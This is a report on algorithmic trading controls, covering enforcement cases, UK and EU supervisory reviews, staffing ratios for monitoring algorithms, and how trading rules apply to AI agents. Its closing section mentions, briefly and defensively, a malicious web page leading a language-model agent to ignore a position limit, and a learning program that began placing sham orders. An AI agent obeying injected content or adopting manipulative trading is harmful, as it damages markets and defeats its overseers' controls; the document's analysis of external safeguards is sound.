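| Firm and year of penalty | Failure | Firm's loss | Penalty | What regulators faulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2013 | Obsolete code sent millions of unwanted orders | More than $460 million | $12 million | Limits, people, testing |
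| Morgan Stanley, 2014 | Client far exceeded its credit limit | – | $4 million | Limits |
| Goldman Sachs, 2015 | Software sent 16,000 mispriced options orders | About $38 million | $7 million | Limits, people, testing |
| Merrill Lynch, 2016 | Oversized orders disrupted the market at least 15 times | – | $12.5 million | Limits |
| Citigroup (UK), 2024 | Trader entered a $58 million basket as $444 billion | $48 million | £61.6 million | Limits, people, testing |
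| Citigroup (Germany), 2024 | Ineffective limits and safeguards against erroneous orders | – | €12.975 million | Limits |
| TD Securities, 2026 | Loose limits and unreviewed overrides | – | $85,000, or $225,000 with a related case | Limits, people |

### Limits that existed on paper

Regulators faulted limits in all of these cases, though most of the firms had some. Usually a limit was too high, covered the wrong orders or could be overridden. After investigations or errors, Merrill cut some of its limits from 25 million shares to 50,000, TD Securities cut its volume limit from 500% of the daily average to 30%, and Citigroup cut its limit on single orders by seven-eighths. Such large cuts suggest that the earlier limits had little to do with what the businesses needed.

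The law explains part of this pattern. The market access rule is mostly about limits, so the SEC will tend to find fault with a firm's limits even where poor monitoring did as much damage. UK regulators enforce duties on both limits and monitoring, and they criticised Citigroup for both, but the FCA treated the missing hard block on baskets as the core of the case.

The human errors at Citigroup and Goldman also called for different remedies. Citigroup's monitoring staff did not intervene when they should have, and more vigilance would have helped. At Goldman, an employee intervened by removing a control that was working. That employee needed to know about the new software, and should have had to get someone else's approval before lifting a block.

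Penalties bear little relation to losses. Merrill paid slightly more than Knight, though it had no comparable loss, and Citigroup's UK fines exceeded its trading loss. TD Securities' $85,000 fine was probably less than the cost of employing one good risk manager for a year, which may help explain why Cowen did not make the repairs it had promised.

These cases cannot show how often monitoring works, because failures that staff catch in time rarely become public. If the Electronic Execution desk had telephoned the trader at 08:57, Citigroup might have lost only a few million dollars, and few people outside the bank and its regulators would have heard about it. The three earlier incidents at Citigroup, one involving more than a million unwanted orders, are known in this detail because the PRA described them when it punished the bank for the fourth.

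A lack of recent cases could reflect less enforcement rather than better controls. The SEC brought fewer cases in current chairman Paul Atkins's first six months than in the past, according to Mondaq's *SEC Enforcement Trends in the First Six Months*. Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2025 Year-End Update* (2026) reports that the agency's 2026 budget request provided for 1,178 enforcement staff, almost 17% fewer than it had in 2024. Firms' incident records would be much better evidence of whether controls have improved, particularly if they included bad orders that someone stopped within a minute.

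## What UK and EU supervisors find when they inspect firms

Supervisors also examine firms that have had no public accident. In a thematic review, a regulator asks similar questions of several firms and publishes its findings without naming the firms. The FCA published findings on algorithmic trading in 2018 and 2025, and ESMA coordinated a related exercise across the EU in 2024. Both regulators found that firms generally had the required limits but did not always govern them well.

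### How a review works

Supervisors start a review with documents that firms must already produce, chiefly the yearly self-assessment under Article 9 of the European Commission's RTS 6 and the validation report based on it. ESMA expects firms to go through RTS 6 article by article in the self-assessment and state whether they consider themselves compliant with each one, which makes gaps easier to spot.

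For its 2025 review, the FCA read each firm's latest self-assessment, validation report and supporting documents. It checked whether each firm had addressed every part of RTS 6 and what evidence the firm had for its conclusions. The FCA then sent a data request and examined the areas that had stood out more closely, partly through meetings with the firms.

Under the FCA Handbook's *MAR 7A.3 Requirements for algorithmic trading*, a firm must hand over a description of its strategies, its trading limits, details of its tests and a time-sequenced record of all its orders within 14 days of a request. The order records are especially useful because a regulator can use them to check a firm's description of an algorithm against what the algorithm did.

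Afterwards, each firm gets private feedback. The regulator may also ask for an attestation, a formal statement, usually signed by a senior person, that the firm has fixed a problem or will fix it. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request, reports that the FCA used attestations with two of the ten firms, but not what those firms had to fix. A Senior Manager who signs an attestation will find it hard to argue later that they didn't know about the problem.

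### The 2018 baseline

The FCA's February 2018 report drew on several reviews from before MiFID II took effect, so it mostly shows how ready firms were for the new rules. The FCA's work covered principal trading firms, investment banks and investment managers, but the report doesn't give the number of firms. In one review, the FCA interviewed traders, quantitative researchers and software developers, and met risk and compliance staff and senior managers. The FCA told banks regulated by both itself and the PRA to read the PRA's parallel publication as well.

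Every firm had controls in the main areas that Article 15 of RTS 6 covers, but some were much cruder than others. The FCA set out the differences roughly as follows:

| Control | Basic version | Enhanced version |
|---|---|---|
| Market and credit limits | One overall limit for the whole day | Separate limits for parts of the business over short periods, or for each security |
| Order size | Fixed limits for each client or strategy | Limits that adjust to a security's usual volume and the amount available at the best price |
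| Message limits | One cap for the whole day | Caps for each 15 minutes, for example, or for each security |
| Execution throttles | Count repeated orders | Count rejected orders as well |
| Price collars | Compare the order's price with the market price | Also estimate how far the order will move the price |

A daily message cap can take much longer to stop a faulty program than a cap set for each quarter-hour. Suppose a firm caps its messages at 2 million a day and a faulty program starts sending 100 orders a second. On its own, the program would take more than five and a half hours to reach the cap. If the firm divided the cap evenly among the 34 quarter-hours of a London trading day, the program would reach the quarter-hour limit in under ten minutes.

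Some firms applied a single limit to many clients or strategies, so they set it far above normal trading. The FCA also warned that firms may set limits too high if changing them is too burdensome. It preferred to let authorised front-office staff adjust specific limits to levels agreed in advance with the risk function. This seems a sensible compromise, provided someone checks that a limit raised in a volatile week comes down again, a check that nobody at Citigroup made for two years.

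Some firms had dedicated monitoring teams, with audible and on-screen alerts when trading reached levels such as 50% and 80% of a limit. Others didn't formally log breaches, so their senior managers couldn't see problems building up.

At most small specialist firms, compliance teams took part in developing and testing algorithms but didn't necessarily know enough to ask the right questions. At larger firms, compliance teams weren't always fully involved. Small firms also often combined the risk function with other jobs, which made its independence hard to demonstrate.

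### A warning in 2023

On 4 August 2023 the FCA wrote to the chief executives of principal trading firms. *Our supervisory strategy for Principal Trading Firms* (2023) refers to the weaknesses the FCA had seen in 2018 and announces a review of compliance with RTS 6. Boards had until the end of September to discuss the letter and agree on what to do.

In the letter, the FCA said it knew of no recent flash crash that anyone had attributed to these firms, and it thought most of them took their obligations seriously. But it said some didn't know the requirements well enough, and a minority needed a "mindset change" about being regulated.

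The letter also gave firms time to prepare, and some probably improved their self-assessments because they expected the FCA to read them. That is a good result for a supervisor, but it makes the later findings a less reliable guide to how firms behave when they don't expect an inspection.

### Ten trading firms in 2025

On 21 August 2025, the FCA published its findings on ten large, medium and small principal trading firms. All had adequate pre-trade controls, and many ran them on an internal server, so an order that breached a limit couldn't leave the firm. Knight Capital's router had no adequate check on orders before they left.

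Firms were also cautious about putting algorithms into live trading, introducing them in phases. Some began with small pilot trades that staff watched closely. When firms brought an algorithm to a new market, many reviewed it as thoroughly as they would a new algorithm, even if it had run elsewhere for years.

Most of the weaknesses concerned people and records. Some firms had not clearly defined or documented who owned the pre-trade and post-trade controls. If a limit has no owner, it may be unclear who should tighten it when trading changes or who may raise it when it blocks a good order. Some compliance staff had little oversight of the controls and understood them poorly. Some also lacked the technical knowledge to challenge traders about an algorithm's behaviour.

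The best inventories described what each algorithm was meant to do, who owned it, who could operate it and where it traded, and some also listed its risk limits. Some inventories left out the approved operators. A description of intended behaviour especially helps a risk manager judge whether an alert matters. Citigroup's monitoring teams lacked that kind of knowledge.

Firms differed most in how they handled changes to algorithms. Some required a Senior Manager to approve every change, however small, and some looked for important changes that staff had wrongly classed as minor. Others hadn't clearly documented what counted as a material change, or gave the board no information about deployments. At a firm that makes dozens of changes a day, a Senior Manager's approval of each one could easily become a formality.

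Firms that used algorithms from outside vendors relied on the vendors' simulation tests, and some didn't understand well how the vendors had developed the algorithms. Some firms that ran their own tests considered too few market scenarios, while others quickly added each new episode of market stress to their test data.

Self-assessments were better than in 2018, but some skipped parts of RTS 6, including the sections on outsourced IT and compliance training. A firm that doesn't assess its compliance training is less likely to discover that its compliance staff can't understand the algorithms. Some firms had outside auditors review their self-assessments, which often produced a list of improvements that the firm then tracked.

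The FCA found that, in some cases, a small number of staff had to investigate and close a significant volume of market-abuse alerts, and it saw "significant resourcing pressure". For example, if three people can each close 30 alerts a day and 100 arrive daily, 200 alerts are waiting after 20 working days. A new alert then waits more than two days, even if staff deal with them strictly in order.

Such a backlog in market-abuse alerts delays reports to the regulator. A backlog in real-time alerts would be much more dangerous, but the FCA didn't report whether the staff who handle them could keep up. Its published findings have sections on governance, testing, risk controls and market-abuse surveillance, but none on real-time monitoring under Article 16.

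### ESMA's action and the guidance that followed

ESMA began this work after the flash crash of May 2022, which coincided with Citigroup's mistaken sale. ESMA and national regulators first sent questionnaires to a sample of EU investment firms. In January 2024, ESMA (2024) launched a common supervisory action, in which national regulators examine an agreed set of topics in their own countries. The topics were how firms set and used pre-trade controls, how these related to credit and risk limits, who monitored them, and what happened when firms outsourced trading to countries outside the EU.

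In July 2025 ESMA announced that the action had ended. Most firms had built the controls into their trading and risk management, but their practices were "often divergent and not always robust", as Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025) reported. That is very little detail for an exercise on this scale, and ESMA's February 2026 briefing repeats the finding without giving the number of firms or a breakdown by country.

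The briefing focuses more on what firms should do. ESMA wrote its guidance on limits in response to the action, so national regulators had probably seen the practices it is meant to correct.

One weakness is a hard block that the trading desk can override or avoid by splitting the order into smaller pieces. Soft blocks are optional but strongly recommended, and ESMA suggests that overriding one should take some effort, such as re-entering the order's details. Citigroup's trader dismissed 711 warnings with one click. Retyping the order might have exposed the mistake, although the trader could also have entered the same number in the same field again.

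ESMA also expects limits on the parent order, each child order and the running total of child orders. The limit on the running total is meant to catch a program stuck in a loop, and it would have caught Knight's router almost at once. It is less clear that the guidance would have stopped Citigroup's basket, because the basket consisted of 349 separate parent orders and the passage on parent and child orders doesn't mention baskets.

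Trading, risk and compliance staff should set the limits together, with help from IT. According to ESMA, the independent monitor can't be, for example, the head of a trading desk, who isn't independent of the desk's traders, or an IT department, which lacks the powers and procedures to challenge the traders. A firm that outsources risk management, even to another company in its group, must keep someone in-house who helps set the limits.

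Firms should also test their limits before using them, after major changes and after any incident that suggests they aren't working. They should record how often each limit is triggered, which takes little effort and could reveal problems. If a limit on order size hasn't stopped any orders in two years, the firm may have had no bad orders, or the limit may be too loose, as Merrill Lynch's were.

ESMA recommends that firms consider testing an algorithm again after changes to trading logic, markets, data feeds, alert triggers or the kill switch. It also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

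The briefing is much less specific about staffing. ESMA says the resources a firm devotes to monitoring alerts may vary with the type and volume of trading and the algorithms involved, but it gives no figure for alerts or algorithms per person.

### How much the reviews can show

These reviews are better evidence about governance and documents than about whether staff would stop a runaway program in time. The FCA doesn't report triggering any limits or comparing them with the firms' normal order sizes. Several of the enforcement cases showed that a control can look adequate in a policy document and still be too loose to stop much.

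A firm's documents can make its controls look weaker or stronger than they are. Some firms in the 2025 review tested their algorithms but had no formal testing policy, so they may have been safer than their files suggested. Citigroup's long list of planned improvements would have made it look safer than it was.

Ten firms are also too few to support many conclusions about the whole sector. If one firm in ten had inadequate pre-trade controls, a random sample of ten would include none of them about 35% of the time. This sample wasn't random, because the FCA chose the firms. The FCA also described most of its findings with words such as "some" and "many", so a reader can't tell whether a weakness affected two firms or five.

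Comparing 2018 with 2025 is harder still, because the 2018 work included banks and investment managers, while the 2025 review covered only firms that specialise in trading for themselves. Firms had also only had to write RTS 6 self-assessments since January 2018, so they had little practice when the FCA published its first report, and some improvement after that was almost inevitable.

Still, a review can find weaknesses before they cost anyone money, and it covers firms that do the job well, about which enforcement cases provide little information. For example, compliance staff at some trading firms question developers closely before an algorithm goes live, a practice that can't be learned about from the Citigroup notices.

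An enforcement case shows what happens under pressure much better than a review of a system's design on paper. Investigators could establish how many alerts Citigroup's HALO program had hidden on the day, but someone reviewing its design would probably have seen a reasonable filter for repeated messages.

Neither the reviews nor the cases give the number of algorithms each person supervises. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic traders* (2026) gives the nearest official figure, 1,575 people registered as an "algorithmic trader". These are presumably the holders of the algorithmic trading certification, so the figure would leave out many of the traders who watch live orders. The FCA hasn't published a matching count of algorithms, and firms count them too differently for a simple ratio to mean much. Figures on alerts per person and response times would largely avoid that problem, but the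 published reviews don't include them either.

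## How many algorithms one person can supervise

No rule sets how many algorithms one person may supervise, so firms decide for themselves. Being responsible for an algorithm can mean several things, though.

Suppose a bank runs 2,000 algorithms around the clock and has four traders on duty, each watching 500. One Senior Manager may answer to the regulator for all 2,000. Whether a trader can stop a faulty algorithm in time depends more on how fast it loses money than on how many algorithms the trader watches. If the fault costs $10,000 a second and the bank can bear a loss of $1 million, someone has to notice it, decide what to do and act within 100 seconds. A trader who needs two minutes would be too late even if they were watching only one algorithm.

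Hiring more people does little about the fastest faults, which only automatic limits can contain. The number of algorithms per person matters for slower faults, faults the limits miss, and decisions after an automatic stop.

### What trading firms disclose

No firm or regulator appears to have published the number of algorithms each person supervises. Large trading firms do publish headcounts and some measures of scale. Virtu Financial's *Form 10-K* for 2025 and Flow Traders' *Annual Report 2025* also describe who does the monitoring, while Optiver and XTX Markets give headline figures.

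| Firm | Staff in all roles | Scale of trading | Instruments per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtu Financial | About 1,027 | Over 50,000 securities in its equities business alone | At least 49 |
| XTX Markets | 300 | $250 billion a day, with price forecasts for over 50,000 instruments | About 170 |
| Optiver | 2,233 | Over 10 million trades a day, with prices for over 1 million instruments | About 450 |
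| Flow Traders | 635 | Thousands of instruments on hundreds of venues | Unknown |

The last column is a poor substitute for a supervision ratio. One program may price thousands of instruments, and several programs may trade the same instrument. In addition, most employees do work other than monitoring. At Flow Traders, for example, more than 40% of the workforce is in technology.

Virtu's operations team monitors its systems 24 hours a day, five days a week, and its traders and risk managers watch the trading models continuously. Its account of the business doesn't give the size of these groups, so the number of securities per person is unclear. If 10% of its staff did the monitoring in three shifts, about 34 people would be on duty at a time, each monitoring about 1,500 securities. If 3% did, each would monitor about 5,000.

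When XTX had 74 employees, its co-chief executive Zar Amrolia told Markets Media, "We don't have any human decision making in trading". Analysts instead checked whether the algorithms were working as designed.

Even a published ratio would be hard to interpret. The Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, reported in *Algorithmic trading* (2021) that some firms treat each strategy as one algorithm, while others use the same algorithm in several strategies. A firm that combines ten programs into 200 strategies and has two people watching them could report five algorithms per person or 100, depending on whether it counts programs or strategies.

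### The arithmetic of an ordinary hour

Research on people who operate several robots offers a way to estimate a workable ratio. The estimate, called fan-out, depends on how long a robot can be left alone before its performance becomes unacceptable (the neglect time) and how long the operator needs to deal with it (the interaction time):

Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

The extra one is the robot that the operator is dealing with while the others run alone. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), which attributes the measure to Olsen and Goodrich, cites earlier work in which one operator could command eight to twelve robots. In an experiment described in *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), people assigned goals to simulated robots in a search task, and the benefit of adding robots began to diminish at about eight. That plateau probably depends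 on the task, and some tasks in the 2014 study showed no plateau.

One person can supervise only a small number of robots when the robots need frequent help. *FleetScape* (2026) used a version of the formula to choose fleet sizes for a study of drone pilots. Each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds, and taking manual control occupied the pilot for about 38 seconds. If every intervention had taken that long, one pilot could have managed about seven drones. The study tested fleets of 5, 10 and 15.

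Trading algorithms can usually run alone for much longer. Suppose each of the bank's 2,000 algorithms raises an alert every 20 hours on average, and each alert takes two minutes to deal with. Twenty hours is 1,200 minutes, so the fan-out is 1,200 ÷ 2 + 1, or 601 algorithms per person.

The bank also needs at least four people to handle the workload. The 2,000 algorithms raise 100 alerts an hour, which would take one person 200 minutes to handle. With three people, the backlog would grow by ten alerts every hour.

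Four people would keep up on average, but many alerts would wait. The next table uses Erlang C, a standard queueing formula that assumes alerts arrive independently and handling times vary widely around the two-minute average.

| People on duty | Share of their time spent on alerts | Alerts that have to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 83% | 66% | 2 minutes |
| 5 | 67% | 33% | 24 seconds |
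| 6 | 56% | 15% | 7 seconds |

Adding a fifth person cuts the average wait by four-fifths, which may be worth far more than their salary if one of those alerts involves a runaway program. Keeping five people on duty for 120 hours a week takes 15 full-time staff, before allowing for holidays and sickness. The independent risk function would need its own staff as well.

### What two minutes assumes about people

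The estimate of two minutes per alert assumes that staff open each alert promptly, know what the algorithm should be doing and judge the alert correctly. If four traders share all 2,000 algorithms, each trader handles an alert from any given algorithm only about once in ten eight-hour shifts, so many of the algorithms will be unfamiliar. If this unfamiliarity raises the average handling time to five minutes, the bank needs at least nine people.

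People also get worse at noticing rare events the longer they watch. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces the research to Norman Mackworth, who published the first major laboratory studies in 1948. In tests of this kind, people watch a pointer that moves like a clock hand and report an occasional double step. Mackworth found a robust decline in detection after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to pay close attention had no effect.

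Later studies report roughly the same timing. According to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, the decline typically appears within 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it in the first 15, and it comes sooner in harder tasks. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* cites a study in which people detected 15% fewer targets after 30 minutes of a monotonous task.

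Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) acknowledge in *Advances in vigilance research* that psychologists still disagree about the cause. People may become less able to tell a signal from noise, become more reluctant to report a signal they are unsure about, or stop looking for a while. A firm would respond differently to each. Clearer screens might help with the first problem, while a trader who is reluctant to report a doubtful signal needs to know that stopping an algorithm unnecessarily is acceptable.

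Serious faults are also harder to notice because they are rare, and a trader may go weeks without seeing one. In an experiment from the 1960s reviewed by Klein and Feltmate, people looked at a row of six disks every two seconds and reported when one was slightly larger. Between 2% and 36% of the rows had a larger disk, and people detected a smaller share of the larger disks when there were fewer of them.

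The problem is probably smaller on a trading desk than in these experiments, because calls, conversations and changing markets interrupt the monotony. Alerts also reduce how much staff have to watch. The findings apply best to faults that trigger no alert, such as an algorithm that slowly loses money through normal-looking trades. Short breaks are an easy precaution. In one early study, 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline.

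Alerts bring a different problem, because people can become slower to respond when many are false. Christopher Bonafide and colleagues used video at a children's hospital to study how nurses responded to alarms from patient monitors. The Hospitalist reported that 210 hours of video captured about 5,000 alarms. Only 13% of those in intensive care and 1% of those on the ordinary ward needed action. Nurses who had recently been exposed to more alarms that needed no action took longer to reach the bedside. The paper, *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, also cites experiments in which people quickly learned to ignore alarms, or respond to them more slowly, when many were false.

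A later study filmed 551 hours of care by 38 nurses and recorded 11,745 alarms, about 21 an hour, of which 50 needed action (Becker's Hospital Review, *Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms*). The adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes. At the bank, four traders on duty would each face 25 alerts an hour. If trading alerts needed action as rarely as those alarms did, a trader who handled 200 in a shift would usually find at most one that mattered.

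The hospital results don't prove that useless alarms make people careless. Nurses can often tell from experience that an alarm is trivial, so responding slowly may be a sensible use of their time. But the one alarm in 235 that matters may look like the others. Traders have the same difficulty, and a trader who took ten minutes to open an alert would be far too late for many faults.

Firms can use software to filter alerts, but staff may then trust it too readily, a tendency called automation bias. They may follow a wrong recommendation or overlook a problem the software didn't flag. This is hard to correct through experience if the software is usually right. The bank's algorithms raise 2,400 alerts a day. Suppose a program dismisses 95% of them and is wrong about one dismissal in 1,000. It would hide about two real faults a day, but a person who rechecks 50 dismissed alerts a day would find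 one only about every 20 days. By then, the team may be treating the rechecks as a formality.

### When the alerts arrive together

The staffing arithmetic also works only if algorithms go wrong independently, but they often share price feeds, servers and code. If one of the bank's price feeds freezes, 600 of the 2,000 algorithms that use it could each raise an alert within a minute.

At two minutes each, the 600 alerts would take 1,200 minutes to handle. Five people have 300 minutes between them each hour but already spend 200 on routine alerts, so they would need 12 hours to clear the backlog. To handle all 600 individually within five minutes, the bank would need 240 people. Yet the burst would add only about 1% to the month's total of about 53,000 alerts, so a manager looking at the monthly average would hardly notice it.

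Reviewing Citigroup's 284 alerts in 2022 at two minutes each would have taken one person more than nine hours, although a single call to the trader could have dealt with them all.

Research on supervising robots shows the same gap between average and peak workload. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how much help single robots needed and estimated the workload of a person supervising ten. Robots handling test tubes would take up 31% of the operator's time, and robots handling disks 8.5%. But the paper warns that these averages "do not bound simultaneous alerts or waiting times". It proposes staggering the robots' work and pausing only the one that needs help. A bank can't stagger the alerts caused by a market shock, and pausing one half of a hedged trade may increase risk.

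Market stress can produce a burst of alerts even when every system is working properly. The AFM found that some trading firms used fixed thresholds for market-abuse alerts, which can generate many alerts in volatile markets, while other firms adjusted the thresholds to recent conditions. Real-time alerts could have the same problem. Adjusting their thresholds would produce fewer alerts, but a threshold that rises with volatility could also hide an algorithm that is helping to cause the volatility.

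A fault at one firm can also set off alerts at many others. Min and Borch, who drew on 189 interviews with market participants and fieldwork at a trading firm, describe automated markets as tightly coupled because competing systems read and respond to the same data. They argue that practices that make a single firm more reliable can, in some conditions, make the whole market less stable. The simultaneous pauses in the 2010 flash crash fit that pattern.

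### Does the number of algorithms matter?

One view is that people supervise exceptions and limits, so the number of algorithms hardly matters. If the bank doubled its algorithms to 4,000 but each one raised alerts half as often, its staff would have the same amount of work. On this view, a firm should improve its software and limits, then base its staffing on the number of alerts that remain.

At Virtu, for example, some controls lock a strategy when it breaches a limit, and a person has to reset it by hand. A locked strategy can't send more bad orders while it waits, so if the person responds slowly, the firm mostly loses business. Virtu's controls also add a small delay to its trading and can prevent it from earning outsized returns in extreme markets.

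Staff still have to judge whether to restart each locked strategy, though. If 600 lock at once, they have 600 decisions to make, and every minute of lost trading puts pressure on them to decide quickly. Under the workload argument, all reductions in alerts also count equally. But a firm can halve its alerts by fixing faults or by raising thresholds, and the monthly figures would look the same.

Critics of high ratios of algorithms to supervisors argue that one person cannot keep up when faults are correlated, because hundreds of algorithms need attention at once, when the market is moving fastest and the cause is least clear. With more algorithms, more can fail at once and there are more ways for them to affect each other. Ten algorithms form 45 pairs, while 2,000 form almost 2 million. Most pairs will never interact, but nobody can check them all to find the ones that might.

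One decision can cover many algorithms. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* explains that sending a single command to several robots cuts the time the operator spends on each. Similarly, if a trader takes five minutes to realise that a price feed has frozen and then pauses all 600 algorithms that use it, the decision takes half a second per algorithm, so the number of algorithms matters very little.

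Grouping alerts by cause works only if the trader can identify what the algorithms have in common and has a switch that stops that group. Knight Capital's staff could not tell in time which system was at fault. Grouping can also hide a second problem. If 590 of 600 alerts come from a frozen data feed and ten from algorithms that have reacted to it by selling heavily, a summary that reads "600 alerts, one feed" would make those ten easy to miss.

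The case for supervising only exceptions is convincing in an ordinary hour, when the workload depends on how often alerts arrive and how long each one takes. It is much weaker when a shared fault affects many algorithms at once, which is when supervision matters most. The number of algorithms per person is therefore probably a less useful guide than the size of the largest group that could fail together and whether one person can stop that group in a single step. A bank's 2,000 algorithms in 40 separate groups may be easier to supervise than 300 that all depend on the same feed.

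### Data that could settle it

Alert logs would provide much of the evidence. For each alert, a regulator would need to know which algorithm raised it, what caused it, when someone opened it and what that person did. The regulator would also need the number of people on duty and a list of the systems that the algorithms share.

With those records from several firms, the regulator could compare desks that handle the same number of alerts per person but run different numbers of algorithms. If response times and losses were similar, the number of algorithms would hardly matter. If desks with more algorithms responded more slowly, particularly during bursts, that would support the critics. The comparison would have to adjust for the kind of trading, since an options market maker may have more complicated alerts than a broker's execution desk.

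The regulator should look separately at the busiest few minutes, because averages would not be enough. In the example of the frozen feed, the burst makes up about 1% of the month's alerts, so a report on the fastest 99% of responses would leave most of it out. Firms are easier to compare when a shock hits many of them at once. Flow Traders mentions two such shocks from 2025, the volatility around the US tariff announcement and the wave of forced cryptocurrency sales on 10 October.

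A firm could use drills to test how many algorithms its staff can supervise, without waiting for a crisis. In a realistic test system, it could freeze a price feed for 50 algorithms, then 300, then 600, without warning staff, and add a few unrelated faults each time. It would measure how long staff took to find the common cause, stop the affected algorithms and notice the unrelated faults. If those times barely rose with the number of algorithms, the firm would have good grounds for a high ratio of algorithms to staff. If staff handled 50 well but missed the unrelated faults at 300, the firm would know that its limit lay roughly between those numbers.

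## How the trading rules apply to AI agents that trade

MiFID II and RTS 6 apply to AI agents that trade because they cover any program that sets a parameter of an order, although ESMA notes that neither specifically mentions AI. When the European Commission adopted RTS 6 in 2016, a trading program usually behaved differently only after someone had changed its code or settings. A program that learns from market data can change overnight without new code. An AI agent built on a large language model may also trade differently because of a headline, a reworded instruction or an update to the vendor's model.

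Large firms don't yet seem to use such agents for much trading. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June 2026, that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. In the United States, Greg Ruppert of FINRA said in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that the types of agents firms were beginning to explore included ones that devise strategies and execute trades.

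Retail brokers have moved faster, and several now let customers connect an agent to their accounts. Robinhood launched its version in July 2026, and at least 50,000 of its roughly 14 million active users showed interest within a month, according to *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* (Adoni, 2026).

### Who answers for an agent's orders

Robinhood told Adoni that customers are solely responsible for how they build their agents and what the agents do. Two members of Congress, Foster and Sherman (2026), wrote to the SEC's chairman with five colleagues and pointed out that brokers' disclosures disclaim any supervision or monitoring of these agents. They asked 13 questions, including whether the SEC had required position limits and whether its legal powers were sufficient.

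A disclaimer may settle who bears a customer's loss, but it probably doesn't remove the duties that protect the market. Under the market access rule, the broker-dealer that sends an order to an exchange must check it, whether a person or an AI agent created it.

In the EU, ESMA considers that a party executing an order initiated by another party's algorithm is itself trading algorithmically and must comply with RTS 6. A European broker could therefore have to apply RTS 6 to orders from a customer's agent, even though the customer chose the model and wrote its instructions.

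US and UK regulators have issued little that is specific to trading agents. The *GenAI* chapter of FINRA's 2026 oversight report explains that FINRA's rules are meant to be technologically neutral and continue to apply. It suggests that firms consider where a person should oversee an agent, how to track its actions and how to restrict them. *SEC's 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* (Almazora, 2026) reports that SEC examiners will look at "super intelligence threats", but an examination priority creates no new duty. According to Adoni, the FCA's July 2026 review of AI in financial services did not refer directly to agentic trading.

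### Limits and kill switches still work

A price collar works the same way however the program set its price. But the control has to be outside the model. An instruction that forbids an agent to hold more than $10 million of one stock isn't a hard block, because the model might misinterpret it or a malicious web page might cause the model to ignore it.

Academic designs for AI trading agents often lack controls that work independently of the language model. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, examined 15 designs. None of the papers described a way to halt trading without waiting for the model, and none of the seven designs with public code enforced a position limit outside it. That code also could not execute orders, so a firm using it would have to build order execution itself and could add the controls there.

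Wang and Saxena also simulated a market with 400 agents that traded the way real language models had in their tests. One fake headline crashed the market in every run, because the agents all sold at about the same time, each selling its whole position in a single order. Automatic halts and hard loss limits outside the model prevented the crash.

Choosing the limits is harder than installing them. Firms often base a limit on past orders, but an agent that has never bought more than 2,000 shares at once might try to buy 200,000 after reading a news story. ESMA expects firms to consider the full range of signals that could drive their trading, and whether the technology behind those signals is deterministic (the same input always gives the same output). For an agent, it seems safer to base the limit on how much the firm can afford to lose.

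The kill switch must also work without any action by the model. If staff type "stop trading" and the model takes 15 seconds to respond, its orders stay in the market for those 15 seconds. Staff should be able to cut off the agent's access to every venue, because an agent blocked from one may send orders to another.

### Approving a program that keeps changing

RTS 6 requires a designated person to authorise each substantial update to a trading algorithm. ESMA defines a substantial update as any modification that may alter the algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance, and gives retraining a machine-learning component as one example.

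Suppose a firm has 40 programs that retrain every night. Over 250 trading days, that makes 10,000 updates a year. If all of them count as substantial, someone has to approve 40 updates before the market opens each morning. Retraining once a month would cut the number to 480 a year, but the programs would adapt more slowly.

The firm could instead treat each nightly update as minor, but ESMA warns that small changes can add up. If a program's average order grows by 1% a night, it doubles in about 70 nights, yet a check against the previous day's version would show only a 1% change each time. The firm should compare each new version with the last one that somebody approved.

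Some changes to a language model are outside the firm's control. The vendor may update the model without changing its name, and this would arguably be a substantial update if it altered the agent's trading. A firm can ask for a contract that fixes the version or guarantees notice of changes. FINRA suggests tracking which version a firm used and when, and storing prompts and outputs.

A trader can also change an agent's behaviour by editing its instructions. Changing "reduce risk" to "reduce risk quickly" involves no programming but could affect orders more than many code changes do, so it should probably go through the same approval. The right treatment is less clear for an agent that keeps notes on its trades and consults them later, because it changes a little with every note and RTS 6 has no obvious point at which someone must approve the result.

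### Tests cover less

A language model may respond differently when a test is repeated, whereas a conventional program that passes once will normally pass again. Each test of a language model is therefore only a sample of its behaviour. A standard statistical rule is that if *n* independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. After 300 trials without a failure, an agent could still fail up to 1% of the time, or about ten times a day if it makes 1,000 decisions daily. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in 100,000 decisions, the firm would need about 300,000 trials without a failure.

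Even that assumes that the test scenarios resemble live trading. Tests on past markets can overstate a language model's performance, because its training data may include what happened next. The yearly stress test at twice the highest message volume still shows whether the systems can handle the load, but it doesn't test the quality of the agent's decisions.

### When the trader can't say what is normal

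Article 16 of RTS 6 requires alerts that help staff spot unexpected trading, which they can do only if someone knows what to expect. The trader running the VWAP algorithm in the earlier example knows that it should buy about 3% of the parent order between 10:00 and 10:15. Suppose a firm instead tells an agent to cut its holdings of French banks if the political outlook worsens. If the agent sells €30 million of shares at 11:00, the trader would need to read the news to tell whether the agent understood it well or believed a false report.

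Ruppert similarly argues that agents may lack the transparency and predictability that supervisors usually assume. Learning programs may even discover illegal strategies. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) describes a simulation in which a program that learned by trial and error, with profit as its only goal, began placing sham orders. Market-abuse surveillance could still detect the pattern, but investigators would find no person who had intended it.

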